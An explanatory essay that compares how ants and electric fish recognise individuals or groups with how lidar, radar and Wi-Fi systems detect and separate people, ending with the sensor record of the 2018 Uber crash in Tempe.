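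## Whom ants and electric fish recognise as an individual

An animal can recognise another animal as a particular individual or only as a member of a group. A factory guard who checks badges can tell staff from strangers, but may not know whether the woman coming in today also came in yesterday. A guard in a small office, whose eyesight is no better, knows everyone by sight. For ants and electric fish, the question is whether they use smell and electricity to recognise individuals or only groups.

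### The odour of a colony

A thin layer of wax, made largely of molecules called hydrocarbons, covers the body of most insects. It keeps the insect from drying out, which was probably its original function, according to *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*. Ants also use it to recognise one another. The hydrocarbons barely evaporate, so an ant can smell them only by touching another ant with its antennae or coming very close.

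Ants of one species usually carry the same hydrocarbons, but in proportions that differ between colonies. Genes, diet and nest material all affect the blend on each ant, as *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants* explains. Nestmates even out the differences among themselves by grooming one another and passing food from mouth to mouth, until the whole colony has much the same odour. In *Wax On, Wax Off*, Bos, Grinsted and Holman (2011) found that hydrocarbons also pass from ant to ant through the soil of the nest.

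The mixing removes clues that an ant could otherwise use to tell its nestmates apart. In *Weak patriline effects are present in the cuticular hydrocarbon profiles*, Martin, Trontti and colleagues (2012) analysed 688 ants from 76 colonies of one European species. Colonies with more genetic variety did not have more varied odours. Among isolated ants, the daughters of different fathers had slightly different odours, but these differences disappeared in the colony.

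Biologists test recognition by putting two ants together and watching for a fight. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports such tests on workers from small colonies of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. The workers never attacked a nestmate in 15 trials. They attacked workers from other small colonies in all 15 trials, and workers from large colonies in 14 of 15.

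These results show that workers tell members from strangers, but they don't rule out that workers can also tell one member from another. Some colonies have millions of members, and according to *Phenotypic Plasticity of Nest-Mate Recognition Cues in Formica exsecta Ants*, workers in a large colony are unlikely to be able to learn every individual's odour.

The antennae don't fix the line between members and strangers. Workers of the same carpenter ant species tolerate an established queen from a foreign colony, probably because the signs of her fertility override her foreign odour. Experience also changes what workers accept. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, Moore and Liebig (2024) gave workers foreign worker-laid eggs. Workers from established colonies accepted these eggs only after living with them for several weeks. Workers also learned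 to accept eggs laid by queens of other species.

### A beetle that smells like an ant

If ants check only the odour, they should admit any animal that carries it. In *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22*, Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues (2026) studied a rove beetle, *Sceptobius lativentris*, that lives with velvety tree ants in Southern California. These ants are highly aggressive towards other animals, yet they feed this beetle mouth to mouth, even though it eats their eggs and larvae.

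The beetle makes a little wax of its own while it develops in the soil at the nest entrance, but stops making it in the days after it emerges as an adult. It climbs onto an ant, grips the ant's antennae in its jaws, and scrapes its feet over the ant's body and then over its own. When Naragon and colleagues put a labelled hydrocarbon on some ants, beetles that spent 24 hours with them picked it up. The hydrocarbon blend on a beetle was as close to the colony's average as the blend on an ordinary worker ant.

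Naragon and colleagues tested whether the ants accept the beetle because of this blend by altering it. *Sceptobius* also grooms another local beetle, *Platyusa*, whose wax imperfectly copies the ants'. The researchers let *Sceptobius* beetles that had been living in a colony groom *Platyusa*, and their odour moved outside the range found among the ants. When each beetle then met three ants from its own colony, which had been feeding it, the ants attacked it repeatedly. Grooming could have transferred other substances as well, but the one that *Platyusa* uses on ants seems to pacify them, so it is unlikely to have caused the attacks.

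A silverfish that lives with army ants in Malaysia allows the opposite test, in which a guest loses the colony's odour rather than gaining a foreign one. The silverfish picks up the ants' hydrocarbons by rubbing against young workers. In *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (2011), von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues kept silverfish away from the ants and then put each one back for up to 50 encounters with workers. The ants seized 4 per cent of the silverfish that had stayed with them, 26 per cent of those kept away for six days and 20 per cent of those kept away for nine.

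Isolation might have made the silverfish weak or clumsy, so the researchers gave some of them a day with young workers before the test. These silverfish recovered much of the odour and met less aggression. Workers that had spent nine days away from the colony met only five aggressive responses in 2,777 encounters. Ants make their own hydrocarbons, so they don't lose the odour as the silverfish do.

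Caterpillars of the butterfly *Phengaris rebeli* make some of their host ants' hydrocarbons themselves. Von Beeren and colleagues describe how ants then carry the caterpillars into the nest, apparently mistaking them for ant larvae. According to *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis are not facilitated by cuticular compounds*, a complete match to the hosts' hydrocarbons may be unnecessary, and nobody is sure how much difference ants will accept.

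The ants pick out the beetle as a body, since they feed it, but they are mistaken about what it belongs to. If a thermostat counts as an agent, so does an ant colony, and the ants, judging by odour, place the beetle inside that agent's boundary. A biologist who follows the food places it outside, because it eats the brood. Better chemistry would not have settled the question, since Naragon and colleagues' instruments measured the same hydrocarbons that the ants detect and couldn't distinguish beetle from ant by the blend either. The biologists know that the beetle is a parasite because they looked at it and watched what it ate.

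The beetle responds to the same hydrocarbons as the tree ant, but much less selectively. The ant uses them to tell its own colony from everything else, whereas the beetle treats them as a cue to groom almost any ant, and even *Platyusa*. Wagner, Wong and colleagues found that the beetle isn't specialised on the odour of its host species and could live with a range of other ants if they didn't attack it and it didn't dry out and die on the way to them.

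### Queens that know one another

Queens of some ant species use the same chemical sense to recognise individuals. In the tropical American ant *Pachycondyla villosa*, several unrelated queens may found a colony together, and they form a dominance hierarchy. *Individual recognition in ant queens* (D'Ettorre and Heinze, 2005) reports much less aggression between queens that had already met than between queens that had similar social histories but had never met. Low-ranking queens could also tell a dominant queen they knew from one they didn't when they could smell but not touch her. They could still do this when the other queen was anaesthetised, so they weren't relying on her behaviour.

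The queens' odour blends did not vary with dominance or fertility, which suggests that a queen was smelling identity and not rank. Queens from the same nest did not share an odour either, so odour could not have marked nest membership. *Long-term memory of individual identity in ant queens* (2007) reports that queens of this species and a related one still recognised each other after 24 hours apart.

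These experiments compared acquaintances with strangers. A queen could tell them apart by remembering which odours she had met before, without connecting each odour to a particular rival. A harder test would be whether she treats two acquaintances differently, for example by submitting to one and threatening the other.

The same kind of sense can pick out either a colony or an individual. A worker ant in a colony of a million gains little from telling its nestmates apart, whereas a queen who shares a nest with a few rivals can avoid repeating fights if she recognises each one. But the two cases differ in more than need. Workers' odours are mixed and founding queens' odours aren't, so queens also have more information for telling individuals apart.

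### Recognising a fish by its pulse

The African bulldog fish, *Marcusenius macrolepidotus*, like its relative the elephantnose fish, produces brief electric pulses. The exact waveform differs between individuals and usually stays the same for months. Hanika and Kramer (2005), in *Intra-male variability of its communication signal in the weakly electric fish*, tested whether males use it to recognise their neighbours. They kept males in adjoining compartments, screened off the neighbours during each test and played recorded pulses through two electrodes at the boundary. The electrodes didn't look or smell like a fish, but the males swam up and butted them.

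Males attacked long pulses more than short ones, probably because bigger males produce longer pulses. Hanika and Kramer therefore used strangers' pulses to predict how often each male would attack a pulse of a given length. All five males attacked a neighbour's pulses less often than predicted, at between about a tenth and just over half of the predicted rate. Every recording had the same rhythm, so the males must have used the waveform to tell neighbours from strangers.

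A male could do this by sorting pulses into familiar and unfamiliar. To test whether males could also tell two familiar neighbours apart, Hanika and Kramer played one neighbour's pulses from the other neighbour's side. After two months or more as neighbours, all three males tested attacked more when the pulses came from the wrong side. Both neighbours were familiar, so the males must have distinguished between them. In one tank, one part of the pulse differed in length between the two neighbours by only nine millionths of a second. This is better evidence of individual recognition than the tests on ant queens, though it comes from just three fish.

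The males did not reliably make this distinction during the first four weeks. Hanika and Kramer suspect this was because they were slowly coming into breeding condition rather than learning. If so, the fish could sense the difference all along but had no reason to act on it.

An electric fish may recognise another at a distance where it couldn't sense a stone. Paintner and Kramer (2003), in *Electrosensory basis for individual recognition in a weakly electric, mormyrid fish*, used food to train an African species about seven centimetres long. The two best fish could distinguish artificial pulses when one part was shifted by two millionths of a second. One fish could tell waveforms apart from 130 centimetres away, many times the range at which such fish detect objects with their own pulses. Paintner and Kramer think a separate type of receptor makes this possible. At that distance, a fish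 can have information about another fish's identity but not its outline.

The brown ghost knifefish of South America produces a continuous electric wave. *Coding Conspecific Identity and Motion in the Electric Sense* (Yu, Hupé and colleagues, 2012) describes the wave's frequency as unique to each fish. When two fish meet, their combined waves grow and fade at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. A fish at 800 hertz that meets one at 830 hertz senses a beat of 30 hertz. *Long-term recognition memory of individual conspecifics is associated with telencephalic expression* (2010) reports that knifefish learn to recognise each other by this beat alone. A knifefish's electrical identity may therefore be a single number, its frequency. A knifefish would presumably mistake two others with the same frequency for one fish, at least until it met them together.

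### Sensing with a neighbour's pulses

An elephantnose fish also uses other fish's pulses to find objects. Pedraja and Sawtell calculated how far this could extend a fish's range in *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2024). The fish's own signal has to travel to the object and back, and it weakens with roughly the fourth power of distance. If the object is close to a neighbour, the neighbour's pulse travels almost straight from the object to the fish and weakens with roughly the square of distance. The neighbour can increase the fish's range up to threefold. To sense that far alone, the fish would need to produce about a hundred times as much current.

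Pedraja and Sawtell tested this on five fish, with electrodes that imitated a neighbour's pulses. Every three minutes, one of many small objects in the tank switched from insulating to conducting for a second. A fish that noticed the change briefly sped up its pulses. When the imitation neighbour was on, the fish noticed objects that they seldom or never noticed when it was off. When the electrodes were set farther apart to imitate a larger neighbour, the range at which the fish noticed objects nearly tripled.

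In another experiment, fish had to choose between two objects that differed electrically for only about ten milliseconds, around the time of the imitation pulse, and were electrically identical when the fish's own pulse went out. The fish chose as well as they did with their own pulses. Pedraja and Sawtell's simulations also include pairs of objects, such as a cone and a cylinder, that produce almost the same electric image from the fish's own pulse but different images from a neighbour's. A fish with a neighbour nearby could therefore tell apart objects that it would confuse when alone.

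The sensing system in these experiments extends beyond one fish's skin, but that doesn't mean the agent does. A man who reads his newspaper by the light from a café window is using the café's lamp, but we don't count the café as part of him. The case for a larger agent would be stronger if the fish coordinated their pulses for a common purpose. Fish do sometimes line up and answer each other's pulses within 12 to 15 milliseconds. Pedraja and Sawtell suggest that this may help the fish take turns, but they have not shown that fish do it in order to sense together. The fish's range increased even in tests with electrodes, which have no purpose to share.

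### Sensors and needs change together

These animals can't show us the effect of the sensor alone, because natural selection acts on an animal's senses, signals and needs at once. If ant workers had needed to know each other individually, they might have evolved to mix their odours less, or to have a sharper sense of smell. A difference between two species in what they recognise could therefore come from what they can sense, what they need or both.

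Like the ant queens, paper wasps live in small groups with a dominance hierarchy, so they have a similar need to tell one another apart. They also recognise each other individually, but by facial markings. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* adds that closely related wasps that don't learn faces have visual brain areas of about the same size. Both comparisons suggest that needs have more influence than sensors on whether an animal recognises individuals. They are only limited evidence, though, because wasps and ants differ in many ways, and small changes in a wasp's brain circuits could matter without changing the size of its visual areas.

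A proper experiment would change only the sensor. Pedraja and Sawtell came close by testing the same fish, with the same needs, when the extra pulses were on and when they were off. But they tested how the fish perceived objects, not other agents.

Their method could be extended to agents. Suppose young elephantnose fish grow up in identical tanks, each beside two groups of neighbours. One group chases the fish away from its food and the other leaves it alone. Half of the fish can only see the neighbours, and half can only sense them electrically. A fish can avoid being chased by learning to recognise each bully or by learning which group to avoid, so its need for food doesn't determine which it learns. The experimenters then move one bully into the peaceful group. A fish should still avoid that bully if it learned individuals, but not if it learned groups. If the fish that relied on sight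 differed from those that relied on the electric sense, the sensor would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with the same sense and a different need would show how much the need matters.

Agreement between the two halves would still be weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the fish would have the same kind of brain. This is less of a problem with machines, because an engineer can replace the sensor without changing the goal or the learning program.

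## Laboratory tests of lidar, radar and Wi-Fi as detectors of people

Engineers seldom swap a lidar for a radar or a Wi-Fi receiver and keep the same learning program. They usually want a product that finds people, so they write separate software for each sensor. How a machine divides a scene therefore depends partly on its sensor and partly on what its makers designed the software to detect.

### Lidar and its point clouds

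Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a lidar pulse that returns after 100 billionths has travelled 15 metres to an object and back. The lidar sweeps its beams around and records the position of every spot that returned a pulse. One sweep can produce more than 100,000 of these points, which together are called a *point cloud*. The lidar does not record which points belong to the same object.

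Software usually removes the points on the ground and then groups the rest by how close together they are. *Combining LiDAR Space Clustering and Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2017) uses DBSCAN, a common method that joins points through chains of near neighbours. *Lisco* (2017) merges two groups if any point in one is close enough to any point in the other.

If software groups points less than 30 centimetres apart into one object, it will merge two people walking with their sleeves ten centimetres apart, because each point between one person's left shoulder and the other's right is within 30 centimetres of the next. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) anticipates the same problem in orchards, where a person may stand close to a trunk or post.

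A stricter limit causes the opposite error. If a lidar's beams are one degree apart vertically, they hit a person 20 metres away at heights 35 centimetres apart, so a limit of ten centimetres would split the person into separate groups. The system in *Privacy-preserving Pedestrian Tracking using Distributed 3D LiDARs* (2023) avoids this by ignoring height when it groups points, which also saves computing. It first subtracts the still background, then treats each remaining group as a person. Because it ignores height, it would presumably count a father carrying a child on his shoulders as one person.

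*FLIC* (2020) explains that missing points can also split an object. Some beams bounce off a car and never return, and the holes they leave can break the car into several groups of points. The *FLIC* software bridges these holes. It also discards any group of fewer than 100 points, because its designers wanted to find cars, pedestrians and other road users. It therefore omits a distant pedestrian even if the lidar has measured 60 points on her.

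### Glass that disappears and exhaust that looks solid

A laser pulse can pass through a window and return from the wall behind it. According to *TOPGN* (2024), glass returns a strong signal only when the beam meets it almost head-on. A robot may therefore plan a route through the pane, much as bats flew into upright metal plates that returned no echo. Glass can also act as a mirror, creating what *GRAR* (2026) describes as "virtual points", which show objects where there are none.

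*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restored the missing panes by adding a camera. A vision model outlines the glass in the camera's image, and lidar points on the surrounding frame show how far away it might be. The software then checks whether each proposed pane runs in the direction that the edges in the image imply. A pane at the wrong distance can pass this check from one viewpoint, but it drifts away from the glass in the image as the robot moves, so the software deletes it.

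In nine large indoor and outdoor scenes, this method recovered 82 per cent of the glass with an ordinary camera view and 85 per cent with a panoramic one. The best rival recovered 61 per cent with the ordinary view. But the camera hardly registers the pane either, since its image mostly shows what is behind the glass or reflected in it. A hand would detect the pane immediately by touch, whereas the system infers it from its frame and from what the vision model has learned about windows.

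Detectors that use lidar can also make the opposite mistake and report car exhaust as a solid "ghost object". In cold weather, exhaust condenses into a cloud that reflects laser pulses. Rain and snow mostly add scattered points to a scan, but exhaust adds dense clusters. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2022) presents rules for identifying these clusters. The software looks close behind each vehicle for points that reflect weakly and float above the ground. It also stores each exhaust location for 150 sweeps, or 7.5 seconds, so that it can recognise a cloud that drifts away or that an accelerating car leaves behind.

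In 1,380 sweeps recorded in city traffic, the software found 75 per cent of the exhaust points, and 92 per cent of the points it labelled as exhaust were correct. The lidar and a driver both detect the cloud in the same place, but the driver can also tell that a car can drive through it. The software came closer to making that distinction because Piroli and colleagues knew where cars have their exhaust pipes.

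### What radar measures

Radar uses radio waves roughly as lidar uses light. Many radars send out a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. The range of frequencies in the chirp, called its bandwidth, limits how well the radar can separate one distance from another:

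smallest separable difference in distance = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A bandwidth of 1.78 gigahertz is enough to separate reflections about 8 centimetres apart. A 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel can separate them only if they are at least 7.5 metres apart, which is longer than most living rooms. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) therefore calls such a channel too narrow for fine-grained sensing indoors.

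Radar also measures speed, from the same kind of change in frequency that an insect's moving wings cause in a bat's echo:

change in frequency = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength

A person walking towards a 77-gigahertz radar at 1.4 metres per second raises the frequency of the reflected signal by about 720 hertz. Someone who walks across the beam at the same pace hardly changes it. Reflections from walls and furniture would swamp those from people, so radar software often discards reflections from anything that does not move, which makes people easier to find as long as they keep moving.

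A person's outline is harder to recover than their position. Radio waves that pass through walls have a wavelength of several centimetres, so the body reflects them like a mirror. Only surfaces that face the radar return a strong signal, so the radar may register a chest and one forearm at one moment and only the chest at the next.

Car radars work at shorter wavelengths, but they also suffer from mirror-like reflections and measure direction poorly. In *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars*, Hussein, Guan and colleagues (2025) combined two radars that scan at right angles and accumulated their readings over time. A trained network then reconstructed the shapes of cars, bikes and pedestrians. *GeRaF* (2026) describes getting more viewpoints another way, by using a robotic arm to move a 77-gigahertz radar around an object.

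### Finding people through walls

A radio signal that passes through a hollow interior wall and back keeps only about a sixtieth of its power, and the stronger reflection from the wall hides the reflections from anything behind it. Earlier systems separated these reflections by arrival time, which required about two gigahertz of bandwidth and an antenna array 2.4 metres long. *See through walls with WiFi!* (Adib and Katabi, 2013) describes a device, Wi-Vi, that used a 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel and three antennas, two to transmit and one to receive.

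Wi-Vi first transmits from each antenna in turn and measures how the signal arrives at the receiver. Call the two measurements *h₁* and *h₂*. It then transmits from both antennas together, after multiplying the second signal by −*h₁*/*h₂*, so the receiver gets:

*h₁* + *h₂* × (−*h₁*/*h₂*) = 0

This cancels the reflections from everything that stayed still, including the wall. The device then raises its power and repeats the process to remove what is left. When something moves, its reflection changes and no longer cancels.

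A single receiving antenna cannot normally measure the direction a signal comes from. Adib and Katabi solved this by treating successive reflections from a moving person as if a row of antennas had received them at the same time. The person has to move about 50 centimetres for this method to give a sharp direction.

In 80 trials with eight volunteers, Wi-Vi counted the people moving in a closed room. Adib and Katabi report in *Wi-Vi* that it was always right with zero or one person, but counted two people as three in 15 per cent of trials and three as two in 10 per cent. It estimates the number from how widely the moving reflections are spread, assuming that one person can't be in two places at once.

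Wi-Vi detects people as moving reflectors. It would cancel out the reflection from someone standing perfectly still, along with those from the furniture, and it might count a robot vacuum cleaner as a person. *Through Wall People Localization Exploiting Radio Windows* (2013) used even less information. Its receivers, placed outside a building, detected a person only as an interruption of the straight line between a receiver and a transmitter inside, without registering the person's shape. Two Wi-Fi receivers detected crossings and their direction with almost 100 per cent accuracy.

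Adib, Hsu and colleagues (2015), in *Capturing the Human Figure Through a Wall*, recovered a rough human figure. Their system, RF-Capture, used 20 antennas in an array 60 centimetres wide and chirps with a bandwidth of 1.78 gigahertz. It recorded the reflections from the empty room and subtracted them from those recorded when someone was inside. As a person walked towards the antennas, different parts of the body faced them in turn, and the software combined about 25 snapshots taken over two seconds into one figure.

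RF-Capture was then right 88 per cent of the time about which of 15 people was walking behind the wall, and 98 per cent of the time when there were only two people to choose between. In a test with ten people, it most often confused the two tallest with each other.

The figure had a head, chest, arms and feet partly because Adib and colleagues had given the software a simple model of the human body. The software used the model to decide which reflections belonged to which body part. The reflections still had to fit the model well enough for the software to tell people apart.

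### A radio network trained by a camera

In *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues replaced the simple body model with a neural network, RF-Pose. A network like this normally learns from *labels*, the correct answers for its training examples. People can label a photograph by marking the elbows and knees, but they can't label a radio signal this way because it looks like a few coloured smudges.

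Zhao and colleagues therefore attached a web camera to the radio and recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places around their campus. In each video frame, an existing vision program called OpenPose marked 14 points on every person, such as the neck, wrists and ankles. The researchers then trained the radio network to reproduce these marks from the radio signals received at the same moment. After training, the network used only the radio signals.

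The test scenes were in places that were not in the network's training data. The researchers scored both systems against the correct positions, which human annotators had marked on images of the scenes. For scenes behind a wall, the researchers placed eight cameras on the far side to establish where people were.

| Score (out of 100) | RF-Pose, people in view | OpenPose, people in view | RF-Pose, people behind a wall |
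|---|---|---|---|
| Loose match to the human marks | 93.3 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Strict match | 70.7 | 72.6 | 66.1 |
| Average over ten levels of strictness | 62.4 | 68.8 | 58.1 |

OpenPose has no score behind the wall because it couldn't detect anyone there.

RF-Pose divides a room into people in nearly the same way as a camera-based system because it was trained only to match OpenPose, which had learned from images that people had labelled. If OpenPose had outlined each person together with their rucksack, RF-Pose would have learned to do that too, as far as the radio signal allowed. The agreement shows that a radio signal contains enough information to recover the human outline, but not that a program would arrive at that outline from radio signals alone.

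But training could not add information that the signal lacked. With six radio snapshots, covering a fifth of a second, the network's average score was 30.8. With 100 snapshots it rose to 62.4, because more of the body had turned towards the antennas at some point. The network also worked through walls, although its training included no examples of people behind them, because a wall weakens the signal but leaves its structure mostly intact.

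OpenPose, which supplied RF-Pose's training labels, sometimes detected a person in a poster or in a window reflection. RF-Pose made fewer of these mistakes, which is why it beat OpenPose on the loose match. A poster has no body to reflect radio waves, so RF-Pose had little chance of learning to find the people in posters, even if OpenPose had sometimes labelled them. This is better evidence of convergence than the overall scores, because RF-Pose departed from its labels and ended up closer to the human judges. However, the evidence only concerns which things are bodies, not where a body's edges are.

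The network's own mistakes came from the limits of the radio. It missed people behind metal cabinets and lost track of some people who stood too close together. The radio's antennas could separate only directions at least about 15 degrees apart, which is 1.3 metres at a distance of five metres. Two people side by side can easily be closer than that. The training labels showed them as two people, but the network couldn't learn a difference that the sensor didn't register. *RF-Based 3D Skeletons* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that isolates the reflections from each person before it looks for joints.

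### Recognising people from Wi-Fi

Newer Wi-Fi systems can identify people without reconstructing their figures. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers have been able to aim their signal at a particular phone or laptop. To help the router aim, the device regularly sends back an unencrypted report of how the signal arrived. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, recorded these reports while 197 people walked in various styles. A neural network identified the people from the reports with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

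Almost all the earlier Wi-Fi identification systems that Todt and colleagues reviewed had been tested on 50 people or fewer. Most recognised people by their gait. A few used lip movements or typing, and some worked on people who were sitting or standing. *WhoFi* (2025) describes another Wi-Fi identification system and tests it on a public dataset so that other researchers can repeat the comparison.

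The labels for such a system are people's identities, which contain no information about their outlines, so the network can learn which recordings come from the same person without learning where that person's body ends. Similarly, the electric fish could tell one pulse from another at 130 centimetres, much too far away to sense another fish's shape. The experimenters still chose individual people as the things for the network to recognise. With different labels, a network might have sorted the same recordings by shoes or by mood.

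Zhao and colleagues mention earlier radio devices that measured breathing and heartbeats from chest movements. Such a device could detect a sleeping man whom a gait detector would miss, but it might also count a sleeping dog as a person. The two detectors could therefore count different numbers of people in the same bedroom, even if they used the same radio.

The Wi-Fi sensing standard, IEEE 802.11bf, fixes the format in which devices report their measurements but lets each manufacturer decide how to interpret them, according to *Wi-Fi* (2025), a review of the technology's first 25 years. The people being sensed don't need to carry a device. *SoK* (2025) explains that equipment can either listen to ordinary traffic or send special packets for sensing, and predicts that the standard will help with recognising gait and monitoring vital signs. Todt and colleagues object that the standard includes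 no privacy protections.

Wi-Fi sensing was already in wide use when the standard was ready in 2025. *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) reports on motion detection in more than 10 million router products. The detection was 92.6 per cent accurate in various homes and cut false alarms from 63.1 to 8.4 per cent. Two routers that follow the standard could still take identical measurements but give different results for whether anyone is at home, if one detects movement and the other detects breathing.

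### Reconstructing hidden objects

Radio can also recover the shapes of objects. MIT Media Lab's *Reconstructing Hidden Objects with Wireless Signals* describes mmNorm, a system that builds 3D models of objects behind cardboard, fabric or plastic. *Wave-Former* (Dodds, Lam and colleagues, 2026) added a network that fills in the surfaces that return no signal. This raised recall, the share of the object's true surface that appears in the reconstruction, from 54 to 72 per cent. Precision, the share of the reconstruction that is correct, was 85 per cent.

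The network learned entirely from synthetic shapes, without camera images of the hidden object. However, someone chose those shapes, and each was a complete object with its edges already defined. If the network has learned that mugs have handles, it can add a handle that the radio hardly registered. The parts of the reconstruction that the radio detected are therefore better evidence of what radio can pick out as a distinct object than the parts the network filled in.

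*RISE* (2025) uses indirect radar reflections to detect hidden surfaces. Its single fixed radar directly detects only a small part of a room, but some of the signal bounces off one surface and then another before returning. Engineers usually treat these "ghost" reflections as noise. *RISE* calculates the angles at which these signals left the radar and returned, and uses them to reconstruct the room's layout and detect objects in it. Its test collection contains 50,000 radar frames from 100 paths through real rooms.

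### Finding objects without labels

If labels carry human boundaries into a machine, one remedy is to remove the labels, which several research groups have tried with lidar. According to *OpenBox* (2025), most of their methods first identify the moving points, then remove the ground and group the remaining points into objects. The parts of a walking person or a passing van move together from one sweep to the next while the background stays still, so the software can group them by their shared motion without relying on human judgment.

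These methods generally don't sort objects into kinds such as cars and pedestrians, because lidar points contain too little information about what a thing is. They also struggle with objects that stay still. *Emergent 3D Instance Segmentation from Self-Supervised Point Transformers* (2026) explains that the methods need demanding extra training to find still objects, and that this training makes them less precise. Some researchers add an image model to help, but the paper warns that this reintroduces human bias. Its method uses a network that has learned patterns in lidar points without labels, and can group the points in a single sweep even if nothing moves.

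*Learning to Detect Objects from Multi-Agent LiDAR Scans without Manual Labels* (2025) uses vehicles that broadcast their own size and position to one another, so the lidar points in the space each one occupies can be grouped as one object. A detector learns from these examples and then looks for similar objects elsewhere. It did better than earlier label-free methods on two datasets. Because its first examples are all vehicles like those carrying the sensors, it may be better at finding cars than pedestrians.

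Researchers usually score label-free methods by comparing the objects the software finds with boxes that people have drawn, or with objects that people have placed in a simulation. A high score is therefore evidence of agreement with human boundaries, and stronger evidence than RF-Pose's score, because nobody showed the software the boxes first. But a low score is ambiguous. If the software consistently grouped a woman with the pram she was pushing, it would score lower, even though the two really do move together.

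Wi-Vi gives a comparable result for radio. Without camera images of what a person looks like, it still counted moving people correctly in 85 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on how many there were. Common motion therefore picks out walking people in both lidar and radio data. Because the two sensors work very differently, this is some of the better evidence that sensors converge on bodies, though only on moving ones.

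Even these methods contain human choices, such as not counting the ground as an object and setting the distance at which two groups merge. Sharing what is learned between sensors can also spoil the test, even when no human labels are used. *xMOD* (2025) discovers objects from motion and transfers what it learns between 2D images and 3D data. That may improve both, but part of their later agreement comes from the transfer.

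### A radio that nobody designed

In 2002, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* described a sensor that no engineer had chosen, unlike those in the systems above. Layzell had been trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. He used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in many ways. A computer tested each arrangement on the physical board, kept the ones that scored best, and combined and altered them to make the next generation.

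Working oscillators were very unlikely to appear by chance, so Layzell also rewarded circuits for producing any strong signal. Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within one per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. They were picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. These waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score.

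The evolved circuits had not been given the aerial that a radio receiver needs, so they used the metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to a switch that was open and let almost no current through. Nothing in a list of the parts, which were transistors and switches, would have suggested that the circuit could sense radio waves. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced this result, because its programmer would have had to decide beforehand which features of the surroundings could affect the circuit. Other evolved circuits depended on equally unexpected things, and some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

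Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also responded to people. When someone brought a hand close, the output voltage rose and stayed high for as long as the person remained there. This response emerged without labels and without any designer wanting it, but it depended on more than a person's presence. The voltage fell if the person was earthed, meaning electrically connected to the ground, so a woman holding her hand in the same place would register differently if she touched a radiator.

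## Crash investigations: how vehicle sensors divided up the road

A self-driving car has to act on how it divides up the scene, and its mistakes can injure people. Laboratory tests of lidar and radar don't carry this risk, and the experimenters control where people walk. The car's computers record what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it, so after a crash, investigators can compare that record with what was on the road. They did this in particular detail for the crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

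Investigators write such reports only when something has gone wrong. If a car's software mistakes a cyclist for a van for half a second and the car still gives way, the public never hears about it. The reports can therefore show how a machine lost track of someone, but not how often this happens.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failures.

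Uber's software labeled each object a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

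| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Lidar | Switching between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Staying still |
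| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, although the radar had detected her from more than 100 metres away and the system kept detecting her until the crash. At any given moment, the software had an object in roughly the right place, but it didn't treat her as the same object over time. Each new label in effect replaced her with a new object that had no earlier positions, and the software couldn't work out a speed from a single position.

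One of these breaks came when the lidar took over from the radar. The radar had estimated her speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software counted her as a new object and no longer had a speed for her.

The software also misjudged where she was trying to go because it relied heavily on labels to assign goals. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the same crash notes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could have predicted that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. A person who saw only a dark shape moving across the lanes would have guessed that it would keep moving.

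Uber's engineers had chosen the four labels in advance. The label may have kept changing because a woman wheeling a bicycle moves at walking pace but has a bicycle's frame and wheels beside her. The record shows how badly Uber's categories fitted her, but we can't infer from it what categories a lidar or radar would lead to if engineers hadn't supplied any.

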